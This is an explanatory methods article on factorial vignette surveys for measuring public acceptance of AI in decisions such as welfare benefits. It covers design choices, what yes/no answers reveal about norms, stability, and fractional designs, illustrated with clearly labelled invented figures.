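# Factorial vignette surveys of what AI should be allowed to decide: stable norms and the effects of yes-no answers

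## What a factorial vignette survey is

A factorial vignette survey is an experiment within a survey. Respondents read and judge short descriptions of invented situations, and the researcher varies the features from one description to the next. By comparing the judgements, the researcher can work out how much each feature matters to people. Sociologists developed the method to study how people judge things like social standing and fair incomes. More recently, researchers have used it to study questions about artificial intelligence, such as whether an AI system may decide who gets a welfare payment, and on what conditions.

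### From household prestige to AI

*The Application of Factorial Surveys in General Population Samples* (Sauer, Auspurg and colleagues, 2011) traces the method to the 1951 dissertation of Peter Rossi, an American sociologist. Rossi wanted to measure how strongly different causes influence a social attitude, and applied the technique to the prestige of households. The editorial of *Vignette Analysis* (Verneuer-Emre, Eifler and Dülmer, 2022) credits the original proposal to Paul Lazarsfeld, a founder of modern survey research.

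The early descriptions were very short. Hox, Kreft and Hermkens (1990), in *Factorial Surveys; Multilevel by Design*, reproduce a typical one from Rossi's 1974 work, in which the wife is an architect with a college education and the husband is an artist with a high school education. Rossi could pair any occupation and schooling with any other, even though spouses tend to have similar schooling in real marriages, and could show the descriptions to a proper sample of the population. By 1982 the method had spread well beyond households. Rossi and Nock (1982), in *Measuring social judgements*, collected studies of child abuse, prison reform and distributive justice.

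In 1986 the General Social Survey, a long-running survey of American adults, added a set of vignettes about welfare at Rossi's urging. *A Study of Non-Response and Negative Values on the Factorial Vignettes* (Smith 1986) describes the design. Each respondent judged ten low-income households, seven of them young families and three elderly women living alone. In one sample vignette, a divorced mother has an eight-year-old child and is not looking for work because she has no transport. The father is in prison, and the family has $300 a week. Respondents marked what the family's weekly income should be, including public assistance, on a line from $0 to $600. The features of the young families allowed 270,000 combinations, and each respondent saw only seven, so the analysis had to pool the answers of nearly 1,400 people.

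Many respondents struggled with the task, and about one in five gave at least one family less than it already had. Smith found very little evidence that these people wanted to punish the undeserving. Most of them had probably marked the extra assistance instead of the total.

Only a few such studies appeared each year until 2006, after which the number rose steeply. Treischl and Wolbring (2022), in *The Past, Present and Future of Factorial Survey Experiments*, found 441 publications from 1982 to 2018, with health care, work and crime among the most common topics. Jasso (2006), in *Factorial Survey Methods for Studying Beliefs and Judgments*, extended the theory to cover both beliefs about what is true and judgements about what ought to be in a single framework. A survey about AI can easily confuse the two, since people may call a use of AI acceptable merely because they expect it to happen.

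Vignettes suit research on AI partly because many of the arrangements people argue about do not exist yet. In *AI-Induced Social Erosion*, Chow, Deng and colleagues (2026) used vignettes to ask 248 office workers whether they would still turn to a colleague for help after using AI on a task. They note that vignettes let researchers study plausible near-future technology before it is widely deployed. Vignettes also give researchers more control. *What Influences Readers' and Writers' Perceived Necessity of AI Disclosure?* (2026), an experiment on when writers should disclose using AI, relied on them because researchers cannot dictate how participants use AI in their own writing.

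For government systems, there is also a political reason. *False Consensus Biases AI Against Vulnerable Stakeholders* (Dong, Bonnefon and Rahwan, 2024) studies AI that decides welfare claims faster than officials do but wrongly rejects more people, and argues that public preferences should inform the balance between speed and accuracy. People who lose trust in one agency's AI also lose trust in other agencies' AI, and people in need may stop applying for fear of a false accusation of fraud.

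### The parts of the design

In a hypothetical case, a government wants to know whether the public would accept an AI system that helps decide applications for public benefits. A researcher picks four features of the arrangement and gives each two possible values.

| Attribute | One level | The other level |
|---|---|---|
| Who decides | AI alone | A human advised by AI |
| Stakes | Small one-off payment | Monthly housing support |
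| Explanation | Given | Not given |
| Appeal to a person | Available | Not available |

The features are called attributes and their values levels. (Many sociologists write "dimension" for attribute.) A vignette is a short description built from one level of each attribute. Here is one in full:

> A government office handles applications for monthly housing support. An AI system alone decides whether each applicant receives the support. The office does not explain the decision to the applicant. The applicant cannot appeal to a person.
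>
> Should this use of AI be allowed? Yes / No

And here is the vignette that differs from it on all four attributes:

> A government office handles applications for a small one-off payment. A human official, advised by an AI system, decides whether each applicant receives the payment. The office explains the decision to the applicant. The applicant can appeal to a person.
>
> Should this use of AI be allowed? Yes / No

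Crossing means combining the levels of different attributes so that each attribute's effect can be separated from the others. Crossing all four attributes completely gives 2 × 2 × 2 × 2 = 16 vignettes. Treischl and Wolbring give the example of a larger design with seven attributes of four levels each, which yields 16,384 vignettes. Researchers with designs of that size usually use only a selection of the vignettes.

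A deck is the set of vignettes that one respondent sees. In the benefits case, a deck could hold all sixteen vignettes, or the researcher could split them into two decks of eight. Chow and colleagues had 36 vignettes and gave each participant ten, mainly to avoid tiring people. That is close to the average of nine per respondent in the studies that Treischl and Wolbring reviewed.

### Why the features vary

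An alternative is to ask people directly. In *Reduced AI Acceptance After the Generative AI Boom* (2025), a two-wave survey, respondents chose how much human control is needed for several kinds of decision, including hiring, medical diagnosis and the release of prisoners. For hiring, the share who chose an AI decision with human oversight rose slightly between the waves, from 17.67 to 20.12 percent.

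Figures of this kind are useful for following opinion over time, but much less useful to someone designing a system, because they don't show why people answered as they did. A person who wants a human to decide about prisoners may be thinking of how serious the decision is, or may assume that a machine would give no reasons and hear no appeal. Comparing the answers for hiring with those for prisoners does not help much either, because the two decisions differ in many ways.

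The invented figures below for the benefits case show how badly this can mislead. They are acceptance shares, meaning the percentage of answers that are "yes", and they leave out explanation and appeal for now.

| | Small one-off payment | Monthly housing support |
|---|---|---|
| AI alone | 60% | 40% |
| A human advised by AI | 80% | 60% |

Suppose the government currently lets AI decide alone only on small payments and keeps human officials for housing support. Putting a human in charge raises acceptance from 60 to 80 percent for small payments and from 40 to 60 percent for housing support. A pollster who asks only about the two existing arrangements gets 60 percent for both and may well conclude that people don't care who decides. The pollster misses the effect because higher stakes lower acceptance by the same 20 points, and in the existing arrangements humans decide only the higher-stakes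 cases.

The crossed design includes the two combinations that the government does not use, which show the difference. The average gain, here 20 percentage points, is the attribute effect of who decides. An attribute effect is the change in acceptance share when one level of an attribute replaces another, averaged over the other attributes. With all four attributes, each of the eight vignettes in which AI decides alone matches one that differs only in that a human decides, and the effect is the average difference across those eight pairs.

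Social scientists meet the same difficulty in most real-world data. *Scaling Level of Responses, Heaping and Censoring in Factorial Surveys* (Lang, 2020) gives the example of car sales. Powerful engines, good interiors and high prices tend to come in the same cars, so sales figures alone reveal little about which of these features matter to buyers.

Researchers also assign vignettes or whole decks to respondents at random, which on average gives every deck the same mix of respondents. Crossing separates the attributes from one another, but it does not separate them from differences between respondents. If people who live on benefits mostly received the vignettes about housing support, for example, a difference between the two stakes could be due to a difference between two groups of people.

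Dong and colleagues used a crossed design to study a question very close to the invented one. They combined six gains in speed (one to six weeks) with six losses in accuracy (5 to 30 percent more false rejections), and for each of the 36 combinations asked Americans whether they preferred a public servant or the AI program. Respondents who answered for themselves would, on average, accept a loss of 2.4 percentage points in accuracy for each week saved. Researchers could not estimate that rate from a single system in use, because it has only one speed and one error rate.

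Crossing attributes cannot, however, separate an attribute from what respondents assume about it. Treischl and Wolbring warn that respondents fill in facts a vignette leaves out, often from expectation or stereotype. The benefits vignettes, for example, contain no information about mistakes. Someone who believes that machines err more often than officials may reject "AI alone" for that reason, and the researcher will record the answer as a preference for human decision-makers. Randomising does not remove this problem, because the assumption comes with the level itself. Researchers can address it by stating the missing fact and varying it too. Wang, Sturgis and de Kadt (2026) did this in *Do job seekers value procedure in AI hiring only for error correction?*, a study of automated hiring. They made the error rate a separate attribute, so that a system could wrongly reject 10, 20 or 30 percent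 of qualified applicants whoever made the final decision. Earlier studies of applicants had mostly held performance fixed, so they could not show whether people valued a procedure for itself or for the errors it might correct.

### One vignette at a time, or two

Wang and colleagues used a paired forced choice. They showed 1,919 American job seekers eight pairs of hiring systems and asked which system in each pair they would rather be evaluated by, instead of asking a yes-no question about a single system. In one pair, the first system let AI decide alone, wrongly rejected about 10 percent of qualified applicants and gave no explanation. In the second, a human decided with a suggestion from the AI and applicants received an explanation, but the system wrongly rejected about 30 percent, three times as many. The two systems were otherwise alike.

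Experiments of this type are usually called conjoint analysis, a term from market research, where firms want to know which product customers prefer. Usage varies somewhat. Lang reserves "factorial survey" for designs where people judge vignettes singly, "conjoint" for those where they rank several, and "choice experiment" for those where they choose. Political scientists commonly use "conjoint" for paired choices too. Hainmueller, Hopkins and Yamamoto (2014), in *Causal Inference in Conjoint Analysis*, recommended the method to political scientists because a classical survey experiment cannot show which component of a complex treatment influences people. The Moral Machine, a well-known online experiment about whom a driverless car should spare, also used paired choices.

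Paired forced choices and single-vignette judgments can cross the same attributes, and both yield attribute effects, but they differ in what they reveal about acceptance. In a paired forced choice, respondents choose exactly half of the systems shown, whatever they think of them. A respondent who would ban AI from benefits decisions altogether must still choose one system from every pair, so the data show which systems they dislike less but not that they oppose them all. If the same person judges the sixteen benefits vignettes one at a time, they will answer no to all sixteen. This records their opposition, but the researcher doesn't learn whether they would welcome a right of appeal.

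A single judgement therefore suits questions about what AI should be allowed to decide, while a paired choice suits questions about which of two designs people prefer. Researchers can also collect both, as Wang and colleagues did when they asked job seekers to rate the acceptability of each system on a five-point scale and to choose between the two.

### Steady preferences and forced answers

Suppose the benefits survey finds that acceptance is 20 points higher where a human decides. With a sound design and enough respondents, the researcher can be fairly confident that the change in the vignette caused the change in the answers. But crossing and random assignment are not enough to establish a norm, which is a shared standard about what ought or ought not to be done. The researcher would need further evidence to report that the public holds that a human should decide about benefits.

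Most people have never thought about who should sign off a housing claim, and some may answer the same vignette differently a week later. Respondents must also answer yes or no, even if they are unsure or would allow the system only on a condition that the vignette leaves out. They may lean towards one answer because of the question's wording or the vignette that came just before. Before anyone builds policy on such a survey, researchers should establish whether the attribute effects reflect stable preferences, and how much the forced yes-no answer, the wording and the order of the questions change the norm they report.

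## Deciding what a yes or no is meant to measure

Five people can read a vignette in which AI alone decides on monthly housing support, with no explanation and no appeal, and answer yes to "Should this use of AI be allowed?" for five different reasons.

A teacher who says yes because she sees nothing wrong with the arrangement is making a personal moral judgement. *Social Status and the Moral Acceptance of Artificial Intelligence* (Schenk, Müller and Keiser, 2024) uses "morally acceptable" in roughly this sense, to mean that people judge something good and right with the common good in mind and not only their own interest. A lawyer finds the arrangement unfair but thinks a legal ban would do more harm, so his yes is a policy preference. A claimant whose rent is due would use any system that pays quickly, and her yes expresses willingness to use it. A student has no view and gives the answer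 he thinks most people would approve of. A clerk who dislikes the system says yes out of resigned tolerance, because she assumes the office will introduce it whatever the public thinks.

The researcher records five identical answers, but the respondents would react differently to new information. The claimant might switch to no if human officials cleared the backlog. A poll showing wide opposition would sway the student, and a government promise to abide by the survey's result would sway the clerk. The lawyer might change his mind if he learned that a ban would cost little. None of this would give the teacher a reason to reconsider.

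The philosopher Cristina Bicchieri makes the same point with a different question in *Diagnosing Norms* (2016). In her example, two people agree that a wife should refrain from adultery. One thinks adulterers always get caught, and the other thinks adultery is a breach of trust. If adultery became undetectable, only the first would be likely to change her answer.

Researchers can aim at one meaning by asking a narrower question about the same vignette:

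| Meaning | A question that aims at it |
|---|---|
| Personal moral judgement | Is it right or wrong for the office to decide in this way? |
| Policy preference | Should the law allow the office to decide in this way? |
| Willingness to use | Would you apply through this system if you could also apply to an official? |
| Belief about others' approval | How many people out of 100 would call this acceptable? |
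| Resigned tolerance | If the choice were yours, would you stop the office from doing this? |

Some studies of AI already measure several of these separately. In *Public Acceptance of Various Ways to Use and Treat AI*, Eriksson, Karlsson and colleagues (2025) surveyed 589 Americans about 100 ways of using or treating AI. For personal uses, they asked how acceptable each one was, whether the respondent did it, and whether most people in the country did it. They did not ask what respondents thought other people approved of, which is different from what other people do.

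In *Understanding Privacy Norms Around LLM-Based Chatbots*, Tran, Lu and colleagues (2025) showed 300 American ChatGPT users vignettes about sharing their conversations. Respondents rated whether each use of the data was appropriate and, separately, whether it would concern them. On average they doubted that their conversations would stay private, yet 47 percent had discussed their health with ChatGPT and 35 percent their finances. Using ChatGPT therefore doesn't show that they approved of how their data might be used. Resignation or convenience may explain their behaviour.

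The policy question is the natural one for a survey about what AI should be allowed to decide. A researcher who also wants to report a moral norm should ask about right and wrong too, because otherwise the lawyer's yes would count as moral approval.

### Four aspects of a norm

In *Probing the Character of Norms*, the sociologists Jasso and Opp (1997) give the most developed account of how to measure norms with vignettes. They studied norms about political action among people in Leipzig, in the former East Germany, in 1993, and distinguished four aspects of a norm: polarity, conditionality, intensity and consensus. Yes-no answers are informative about only some of these.

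Polarity is a norm's direction. A prescriptive norm calls for an action and a proscriptive norm forbids it. A bipolar norm does one or the other, depending on the circumstances. Over two-thirds of the norms that Jasso and Opp measured were bipolar and almost 23 percent were prescriptive. Proscriptive norms were rarer but stronger.

If a respondent judges a whole deck, the pattern of yes and no answers gives a fair first idea of polarity, but the wording of the question limits it. Someone who says that AI should be allowed to decide about benefits may not think that the office ought to use it. To find a prescriptive norm, the researcher has to ask whether AI ought to be used. A forced yes-no answer also hides which respondents have no norm on the matter.

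Conditionality is whether the norm holds under all circumstances. A respondent who accepts AI decisions that can be appealed and rejects those that can't appears to hold a conditional norm, though a careless respondent can produce the same pattern. Eight yeses from one respondent are harder to interpret, because the deck may have left out a vignette the respondent would have refused, or the respondent may approve of some of the eight much more strongly than others.

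A study of attitudes to marriage suggests how much the answer format can matter. Robbins, Dechter and Kornrich (2022), in *Assessing the Deinstitutionalization of Marriage Thesis*, showed American adults up to ten versions of a couple's circumstances and asked whether the couple should marry, on a nine-point scale with a neutral middle. About 63 percent of respondents held a bipolar norm, meaning that their ratings fell on both sides of neutral. Another 24 percent never crossed from one side to the other but varied in how strongly they felt, and only 5 percent gave the same non-neutral rating every time. With yes-no answers, many of the 24 percent would have looked like the 5 percent. The remaining 8 percent were neutral about every couple, and forcing them to answer yes or no would have made them appear to hold a norm they did not have.

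Intensity is how strongly a person holds the norm, and a single yes or no does not measure it. Neither does a high acceptance share, since 90 percent of the public may accept an arrangement that hardly any of them care about. Robbins and colleagues measured intensity by first asking whether the couple should marry and then how strong the respondent's belief was.

Consensus is the extent to which people share the norm. Acceptance shares show how far respondents agree about one vignette, but they may not show what people disagree about. In the invented benefits figures, 40 percent accepted AI alone for housing support and 60 percent accepted a human advised by AI. Those shares fit a public in which 40 people in 100 accept both systems, 40 reject both and 20 accept only the human-led one. They also fit a public in which 60 accept only the human-led system and 40 accept only AI alone. The attribute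 effect is 20 points in either case, but most people in the first public do not mind who decides, while everyone in the second does and they disagree about who it should be. Researchers can distinguish the two only by comparing answers from the same person, which is a good reason to give each respondent a deck of vignettes.

Even with finer scales, consensus is a matter of degree. Eriksson and colleagues found that differences between the AI applications accounted for 36.7 percent of the variation in acceptability ratings, and took this as evidence that people widely share such judgements. But more than 60 percent of the variation came from differences between respondents and from noise.

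Lori Heise and Beniamino Cislaghi, however, argued in 2016 that many ways of measuring norms are needlessly complex and that quick ones may give equally valid results. ALIGN's *Specific instruments to measure social norms*, a guide for survey researchers, cites them and notes that some teams have reduced longer sets of answers to approval or disapproval after initial testing. Testing the longer set first is important because it shows a team what the shorter one leaves out.

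### Norms as mutual expectations

According to Bicchieri, people prefer to follow a social norm because they believe that enough others in their group follow it (an empirical expectation) and that enough others think they ought to follow it (a normative expectation). On this account, even a perfect measure of everyone's moral judgements would not show that a social norm exists. *Diagnosing Norms* gives the example of a mother who hits her child, though she may dislike doing it, because other parents hit theirs and would look down on her if she did not.

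In the benefits office, a caseworker may check every AI recommendation because her colleagues do and would think her careless if she didn't. This is a social norm among caseworkers, in Bicchieri's sense. A survey of the general public cannot detect it, because the public doesn't check recommendations or answer to her colleagues. Respondents' yes-no answers are evidence of what Bicchieri calls personal normative beliefs, which are beliefs about what people should do. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Norms*, such beliefs match behaviour only when people prefer to conform if others do and believe that others will.

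Researchers can measure normative expectations by also asking respondents to guess how others answered. Charness, Dimant and colleagues (2025), in *Experimental methods*, describe a procedure that Bicchieri and Erte Xiao introduced in 2009 for the dictator game, in which one player decides how to divide a sum of money and the other has no say. Participants answered yes or no to whether the decider should split the money about equally. They then guessed how many others had said yes, and earned money if they were correct. In the benefits survey, 70 percent might accept the human-led system while most respondents guess that only 30 percent do. Social scientists call this pluralistic ignorance, meaning that people privately hold a view but wrongly believe that others do not share it.

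Krupka and Weber (2013), in *Identifying Social Norms Using Coordination Games*, leave out personal opinion. They asked 199 people to rate how socially appropriate each possible action in a dictator game was, on a four-point scale from very inappropriate to very appropriate. At the end of each session, the researchers drew one action at random. Participants whose rating of that action matched the most common one earned an extra $5 or $10, so everyone had a reason to report what they thought others would say. The scale had no neutral point because participants might have chosen it just as an easy answer to coordinate on.

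Participants rated actions in one of two versions of the game. In the standard version, the decider starts with $10 and can give some away. In the other, both players start with $5 and the decider can give or take. The decider can end up with $6 and the other player with $4 by giving $4 in the first version or taking $1 in the second. The most common rating was "somewhat appropriate" for giving $4 and "somewhat inappropriate" for taking $1. Krupka and Weber then used the ratings to predict what a separate group of players would do with real money. Their model assumes that players weigh money against appropriateness, and they estimated that players would give up roughly $5 to act appropriately rather than inappropriately.

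With this method, a benefits researcher would pay respondents to match the most common rating of a vignette. A person who strongly opposes AI decisions would then rate them as appropriate if she expected most others to do so. The method is useful for studying AI because the payment depends only on other people's ratings, so it works even for systems that do not exist yet.

The method also has a serious weakness there. Charness and colleagues warn that it works less well where no norm exists or several compete, and most tests of it have used the dictator game, where norms seem strong and familiar. Few people have encountered an AI system that decides housing claims. They could agree on a rating by guessing one another's prejudices, and the researcher would struggle to distinguish that agreement from a norm. A government that wants to know what its citizens think should ask first for their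 own judgements and use their guesses about others as a supplement.

### Three meanings of "stable"

Researchers who call survey results stable may be making any of three claims.

- *Repeat agreement*: the same person gives the same answer when the researcher asks the same question again.
- *Robustness*: the answer survives changes of wording or order that are morally irrelevant.
- *Replication*: the attribute effects come out about the same in a new sample of the same population.

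In practice, researchers use "stable" more loosely than this. Erkut, Nosenzo and Sefton (2015), in *Identifying social norms using coordination games*, call norms stable because deciders, recipients and uninvolved observers reported the same ones. Krupka and Weber found almost no difference between ratings collected years apart in Pittsburgh and Michigan. This replicates a pattern of ratings but does not show whether any individual would have repeated an answer.

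Repeat agreement does not guarantee robustness. Some people tend to say yes whatever the question, which is called acquiescence. Such a person may say every week that the office should be allowed to let AI decide, and would say yes just as reliably if asked whether the law should forbid it.

To test robustness, the researcher must first decide which changes are irrelevant, and this is itself a moral question. Participants in the dictator game evidently thought that taking was worse than giving, though an economist might regard the difference as mere wording because both versions lead to the same sums of money. In a study by Schenk and colleagues, 578 respondents judged the use of AI more acceptable in a highly ranked organisation than in a low-ranked one, in settings such as cancer diagnosis and hiring. The researchers write that most moral philosophers would call an agent's status irrelevant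 if its performance is the same. But respondents may have taken the ranking as a sign of qualities the vignette did not mention, in which case they were not simply favouring status. A safer test changes something that nobody could defend as a reason to answer differently, such as whether "yes" appears to the left or right of "no".

Attribute effects can replicate even when most individuals have no settled view. Suppose a researcher puts the two housing-support vignettes to the same 100 people in two successive weeks. Twenty of them firmly believe that a human should decide, so they always reject AI alone and always accept a human advised by AI. The other eighty have no opinion and toss a coin for every answer. These are the results to expect on average:

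| | Yes, first week | Yes, second week | Same answer both weeks |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI alone | 40 | 40 | 60 |
| A human advised by AI | 60 | 60 | 60 |

The attribute effect is 20 points in both weeks, and a large new sample from the same public would also show an effect of about 20 points. But only 60 people give the same answer to a given vignette in both weeks, and 40 of those do so by chance.

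The 20 points reflect the real preference of the twenty people who have one, because the coin tosses cancel out. But it would be wrong to report that 60 percent of the public supports the human-led system, because two-thirds of those yeses came from coin tosses. The two publics described earlier, in which everybody had a firm opinion, had exactly the same acceptance shares. Only repeated questions can show how many real respondents resemble the coin-tossers.

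### From acceptance to permission

Reports on public attitudes often move quickly from what people accept to what a government may do. Written out in full, the argument for a particular use of AI runs as follows:

1. Most respondents, in a sample that represents the public, answer yes to the vignette.
2. People who answer yes judge the use to be permissible.
3. If most of the public judges a use to be permissible, there is a norm permitting it.
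4. So there is a norm permitting this use.
5. Whatever a public norm permits ought to be permitted.
6. So this use ought to be permitted.

The lawyer, the claimant, the student, the clerk and the coin-tossers all count against the claim that a yes is a judgement of permissibility. A defender can reply that better questions will deal with the other meanings and that, when a large majority agrees, few of the answers can be random. If 90 people in 100 say yes, at most about 20 of the 100 can be tossing coins, since 20 coin-tossers would produce about ten noes. This reply works well for random answers but not for acquiescence, which raises the share of yeses instead of moving it towards half.

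Bicchieri's account implies that a judgement can be widespread without being a social norm. Millions of people may each find a use acceptable without expecting anything of one another, and they may be wrong about what others think. Arguably, though, a government deciding what to permit needs only a shared standard, not a social norm in her sense. Jasso and Opp treat norms similarly, measuring them from individuals' judgements.

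A majority of yeses may not show a shared standard, whatever cut-off the researcher uses, because many people say yes to things they have no opinion about. The crossed design helps because if the same people consistently accept AI decisions that applicants can appeal and reject those they can't, they are applying a standard, and the researcher can describe which decisions it allows.

Norms can permit things that ought not to be permitted. *Diagnosing Norms* is largely about harmful practices that survive because communities expect them, including child marriage and the cutting of girls' genitals. Public judgements may also depend on things that ought not to count, as the effect of an organisation's ranking suggests. A practice can also produce the acceptance that is supposed to justify it. Opp (2004), in *'What Is Is Always Becoming What Ought to Be'*, discusses the common claim that once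 a behaviour is regular it turns into a norm. If that happens with AI, an agency could introduce a system without asking anyone, wait until people are used to it, and then cite their acceptance.

The best reply replaces the strong premise with a weaker one, that in a democracy the public's considered judgement is a reason to permit something, provided it violates nobody's rights. Eriksson and colleagues make a more practical point, that innovations need public acceptability to be widely adopted. Neither point is enough to establish the argument's conclusion. Suppose 80 percent of the public would accept AI decisions on housing support without an appeal, though most of them will never apply for that support. Whether the office owes an appeal to a family it has wrongly refused depends on what the family is entitled to, which majority acceptance does not determine.

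## Choosing the attributes and crossing them

Once researchers know what a yes should mean, they must decide what to put in the vignettes. Britain's National Centre for Research Methods (NCRM) lists the decisions roughly in the order they come up: how many attributes and levels to use, what to hold constant, how many of the possible vignettes to show, and how to divide them among respondents. The first decision affects all the others, because each extra two-level attribute doubles the number of possible vignettes.

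### Attributes and levels

Researchers usually start choosing attributes from a theory of the subject. Steiner, Atzmüller and Su (2016), in *Designing Valid and Reliable Vignette Experiments for Survey Research*, wanted to know what Austrians think men and women should earn for the same job. They began with a standard economic equation that predicts wages from education and work experience, looked at earlier vignette experiments, and settled on five attributes: gender, education, experience, industry and parental leave. They gave each attribute at most three levels to limit the number of vignettes, but still had 162.

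No comparable equation exists for the acceptance of AI. For their study of office workers who use AI, Chow and colleagues chose features that workers or their organisations can actually decide, such as whether colleagues can see a worker's exchanges with the AI. They left out the AI's tone, which the company that makes the model largely decides. This is a good rule for a survey meant to inform policy. A benefits office can decide whether to explain its decisions and whether to hear appeals. It can't choose how much is at stake for a claimant, such as their rent, but stakes still belong in the design because the office may want different rules for different payments.

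Anything the researcher does not deliberately vary should stay the same in every vignette. Steiner and colleagues gave their invented employees common Austrian surnames and tied each name to one occupation. They noticed only after the survey that some of the names, such as Weber (weaver) and Schmidt (smith), are also occupations. They think the damage was negligible. In the benefits survey, a similar mistake would be to write "an experienced official" wherever a human decides, because experience would then change together with the decision-maker.

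### Facts that respondents supply themselves

Respondents guess at facts that a vignette leaves out, such as how often the office makes mistakes, so the researcher needs to know which missing facts matter to them. One way is to ask respondents for their reasons. In *What Influences Readers' and Writers' Perceived Necessity of AI Disclosure?*, respondents judged whether a writer needed to disclose the use of AI and explained why. The vignettes described how the writer had used AI, but 102 of the 727 respondents brought up social consequences that the vignettes did not mention, for example that readers might be prejudiced against AI-assisted work. A pilot with one open question could identify most of the important omissions before the main survey.

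If the pilot shows that people wonder about accuracy, the researcher can state one error rate in every vignette or make accuracy a fifth attribute, as Wang and colleagues did for hiring. Stating one rate keeps the design the same size but limits the findings to that rate. There is also more than one kind of error. Bogiatzis-Gibbons (2025), in *Determinants of Citizen Acceptability of Predictive Tools in Children's Social Care*, planned a paired-choice survey about software that helps social workers screen reports about children. It used two accuracy attributes: how many fewer children at risk the social workers would miss, and how many fewer safe children they would investigate. A benefits office can likewise turn away people who qualify or pay people who don't, and a respondent told only that the system is "95 percent accurate" has to guess which kind of error is meant.

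An earlier survey had shown that people understood the term "AI system" in different ways, so Bogiatzis-Gibbons replaced it with "data-based tool".

### How far apart to set the levels

The size of an attribute's effect depends on how far apart its levels are. In the invented figures, the effect of who decides is 20 percentage points. Suppose that each additional wrongful rejection per 100 qualified applicants lowers acceptance by one point. A researcher who compares 5 wrongful rejections with 10 will find an effect of 5 points, and might report that people care more about human control than about accuracy. Another who compares 5 with 45 will find an effect of 40 points, and might report the opposite, though both surveyed the same public.

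Something like this may explain a disagreement in the literature. According to Bogiatzis-Gibbons, Horvath and colleagues found in 2023 that accuracy had the largest effect on whether people accept AI in processing visas and parking permits, while Ploug and colleagues found in 2021 that human involvement and explainability mattered more in medical diagnosis. The medical study described accuracy only in general terms, such as "somewhat better" than a physician, which might have made it seem less important. The two studies also covered different subjects, so this is only a suspicion.

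Levels should therefore cover the range that a real office might reach, and any claim that one attribute matters more than another should name the levels. For a numerical attribute, researchers can also report the effect per unit, but only if each unit has about the same effect. Rocke (2025), in *Fractional Factorial Designs*, a set of lecture slides on industrial experiments, warns that too wide a range produces curved relationships, while too narrow a range produces no measurable effect.

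### Removing impossible combinations

Some combinations of attributes make no sense. Chow and colleagues wanted to compare work done with and without AI, but whether AI is used in private or in view of colleagues doesn't apply to a worker who doesn't use it. They wrote 32 vignettes with AI, which crossed the type of task, the AI's role, its access to company information and the visibility of its use, and four without AI, one for each type of task. They used all 36 to study whether using AI makes a difference and only the 32 with AI to study the effects of how it is used.

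Merely unusual combinations should normally stay in, because the purpose of crossing is to separate features that usually go together. Suppose the benefits researcher thinks that no government would let AI alone decide on housing support without an appeal, and deletes the two vignettes with that combination. Six vignettes with AI alone remain, and only two of them concern housing support, compared with four of the eight in which a human decides. With the earlier invented shares of 60 percent for low stakes and 40 percent for housing support, AI alone now averages about 53 percent, while the human average is still 70. The simple difference has shrunk from 20 points to about 17 because AI alone now appears mostly in low-stakes cases. To correct for this, the researcher has to compare vignettes with the same stakes.

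Lang points out that for larger designs, a computer can search for a set of vignettes that leaves out the absurd ones and keeps the attributes almost uncorrelated. Bogiatzis-Gibbons kept every combination, reasoning that there were no suitable data on what real tools look like and that people would find hardly any mixture of features unrealistic.

### All the vignettes, a random sample or a fraction

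If too many vignettes remain, the researcher can use only some of them. Dülmer (2015) distinguishes random designs, in which the researcher draws vignettes at random, from quota designs, in which the researcher picks one or a few sets that preserve the main features of the full set.

Random draws are simple and work well when there are many of them, such as a new one for each respondent. A single small draw can leave the attributes unbalanced. If a researcher draws eight of the sixteen benefits vignettes at random, the chance of getting exactly four with AI alone and four with a human is only about 38 percent, and the other three attributes can be unbalanced too. Quota designs avoid this. Julia Kleinewiese's *Vignette Analysis* describes a common score for these designs, D-efficiency, which runs from 0 to 100 and is highest when attributes are uncorrelated and all levels appear equally often.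 Methodologists usually consider anything above 90 good enough.

For two-level attributes, a researcher can construct a perfect half by hand. Give each level a value of +1 or −1. Here +1 stands for a human decision, housing support, an explanation and an available appeal, and −1 for the alternatives. Write out all eight combinations of the first three attributes, and set the fourth to the product of the other three. When AI alone (−1) decides on housing support (+1) without an explanation (−1), the product is +1, so that vignette includes an appeal. These are the eight vignettes, with invented acceptance shares:

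| | Who decides | Stakes | Explanation | Appeal | Yes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | AI alone (−) | Small payment (−) | No (−) | No (−) | 65% |
| 2 | Human with AI (+) | Small payment (−) | No (−) | Yes (+) | 65% |
| 3 | AI alone (−) | Housing support (+) | No (−) | Yes (+) | 35% |
| 4 | Human with AI (+) | Housing support (+) | No (−) | No (−) | 55% |
| 5 | AI alone (−) | Small payment (−) | Yes (+) | Yes (+) | 75% |
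| 6 | Human with AI (+) | Small payment (−) | Yes (+) | No (−) | 75% |
| 7 | AI alone (−) | Housing support (+) | Yes (+) | No (−) | 45% |
| 8 | Human with AI (+) | Housing support (+) | Yes (+) | Yes (+) | 65% |

Every level appears four times, and each level of one attribute appears twice with each level of every other attribute. The four attribute effects are therefore as easy to separate as in the full set. The average is 65 percent where a human decides and 55 percent where AI decides alone, so the effect is 10 points.

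### What the missing half conceals

Halving the set loses some information about interactions. Two attributes interact when the effect of one depends on the level of the other. Rocke gives an example from a Swedish maker of ball bearings, whose standard bearing lasted 17 hours in a test. A new heat treatment for the inner ring alone raised this to 26 hours, and a new shape for the outer ring alone raised it to 25, but a bearing with both changes lasted 85 hours.

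To measure the interaction between who decides and stakes, a researcher multiplies their two values in each row of the table and compares the rows where the product is +1 (1, 4, 5 and 8) with the rest. Multiplying the values for explanation and appeal picks out exactly the same rows. The researcher gets one number, which is the sum of the two interactions, and cannot tell how much each contributes. The same happens with two other pairs:

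| This interaction | is indistinguishable from this one |
|---|---|
| Who decides and stakes | Explanation and appeal |
| Who decides and explanation | Stakes and appeal |
| Who decides and appeal | Stakes and explanation |

This would be harmless if the attributes did not interact, but people quite likely want a human in charge only when the stakes are high. The acceptance shares in the table fit this pattern. A human decision raises acceptance by 20 points for housing support but makes no difference for small payments. An explanation always adds 10 points, and an appeal adds nothing.

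The same eight acceptance shares would also come from a second public, in which a human decision adds 10 points whatever the stakes, and an explanation adds 20 points if there is an appeal and nothing if there isn't. In the first public, the government could leave small payments to AI and move its officials to housing support. In the second, taking officials off small payments would lower acceptance as much as taking them off housing support.

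The two publics differ only on vignettes that nobody saw. In one of these, AI alone decides on housing support with no explanation and no appeal, which is probably the case that would worry people most. The first public would accept it 35 percent of the time and the second 45 percent.

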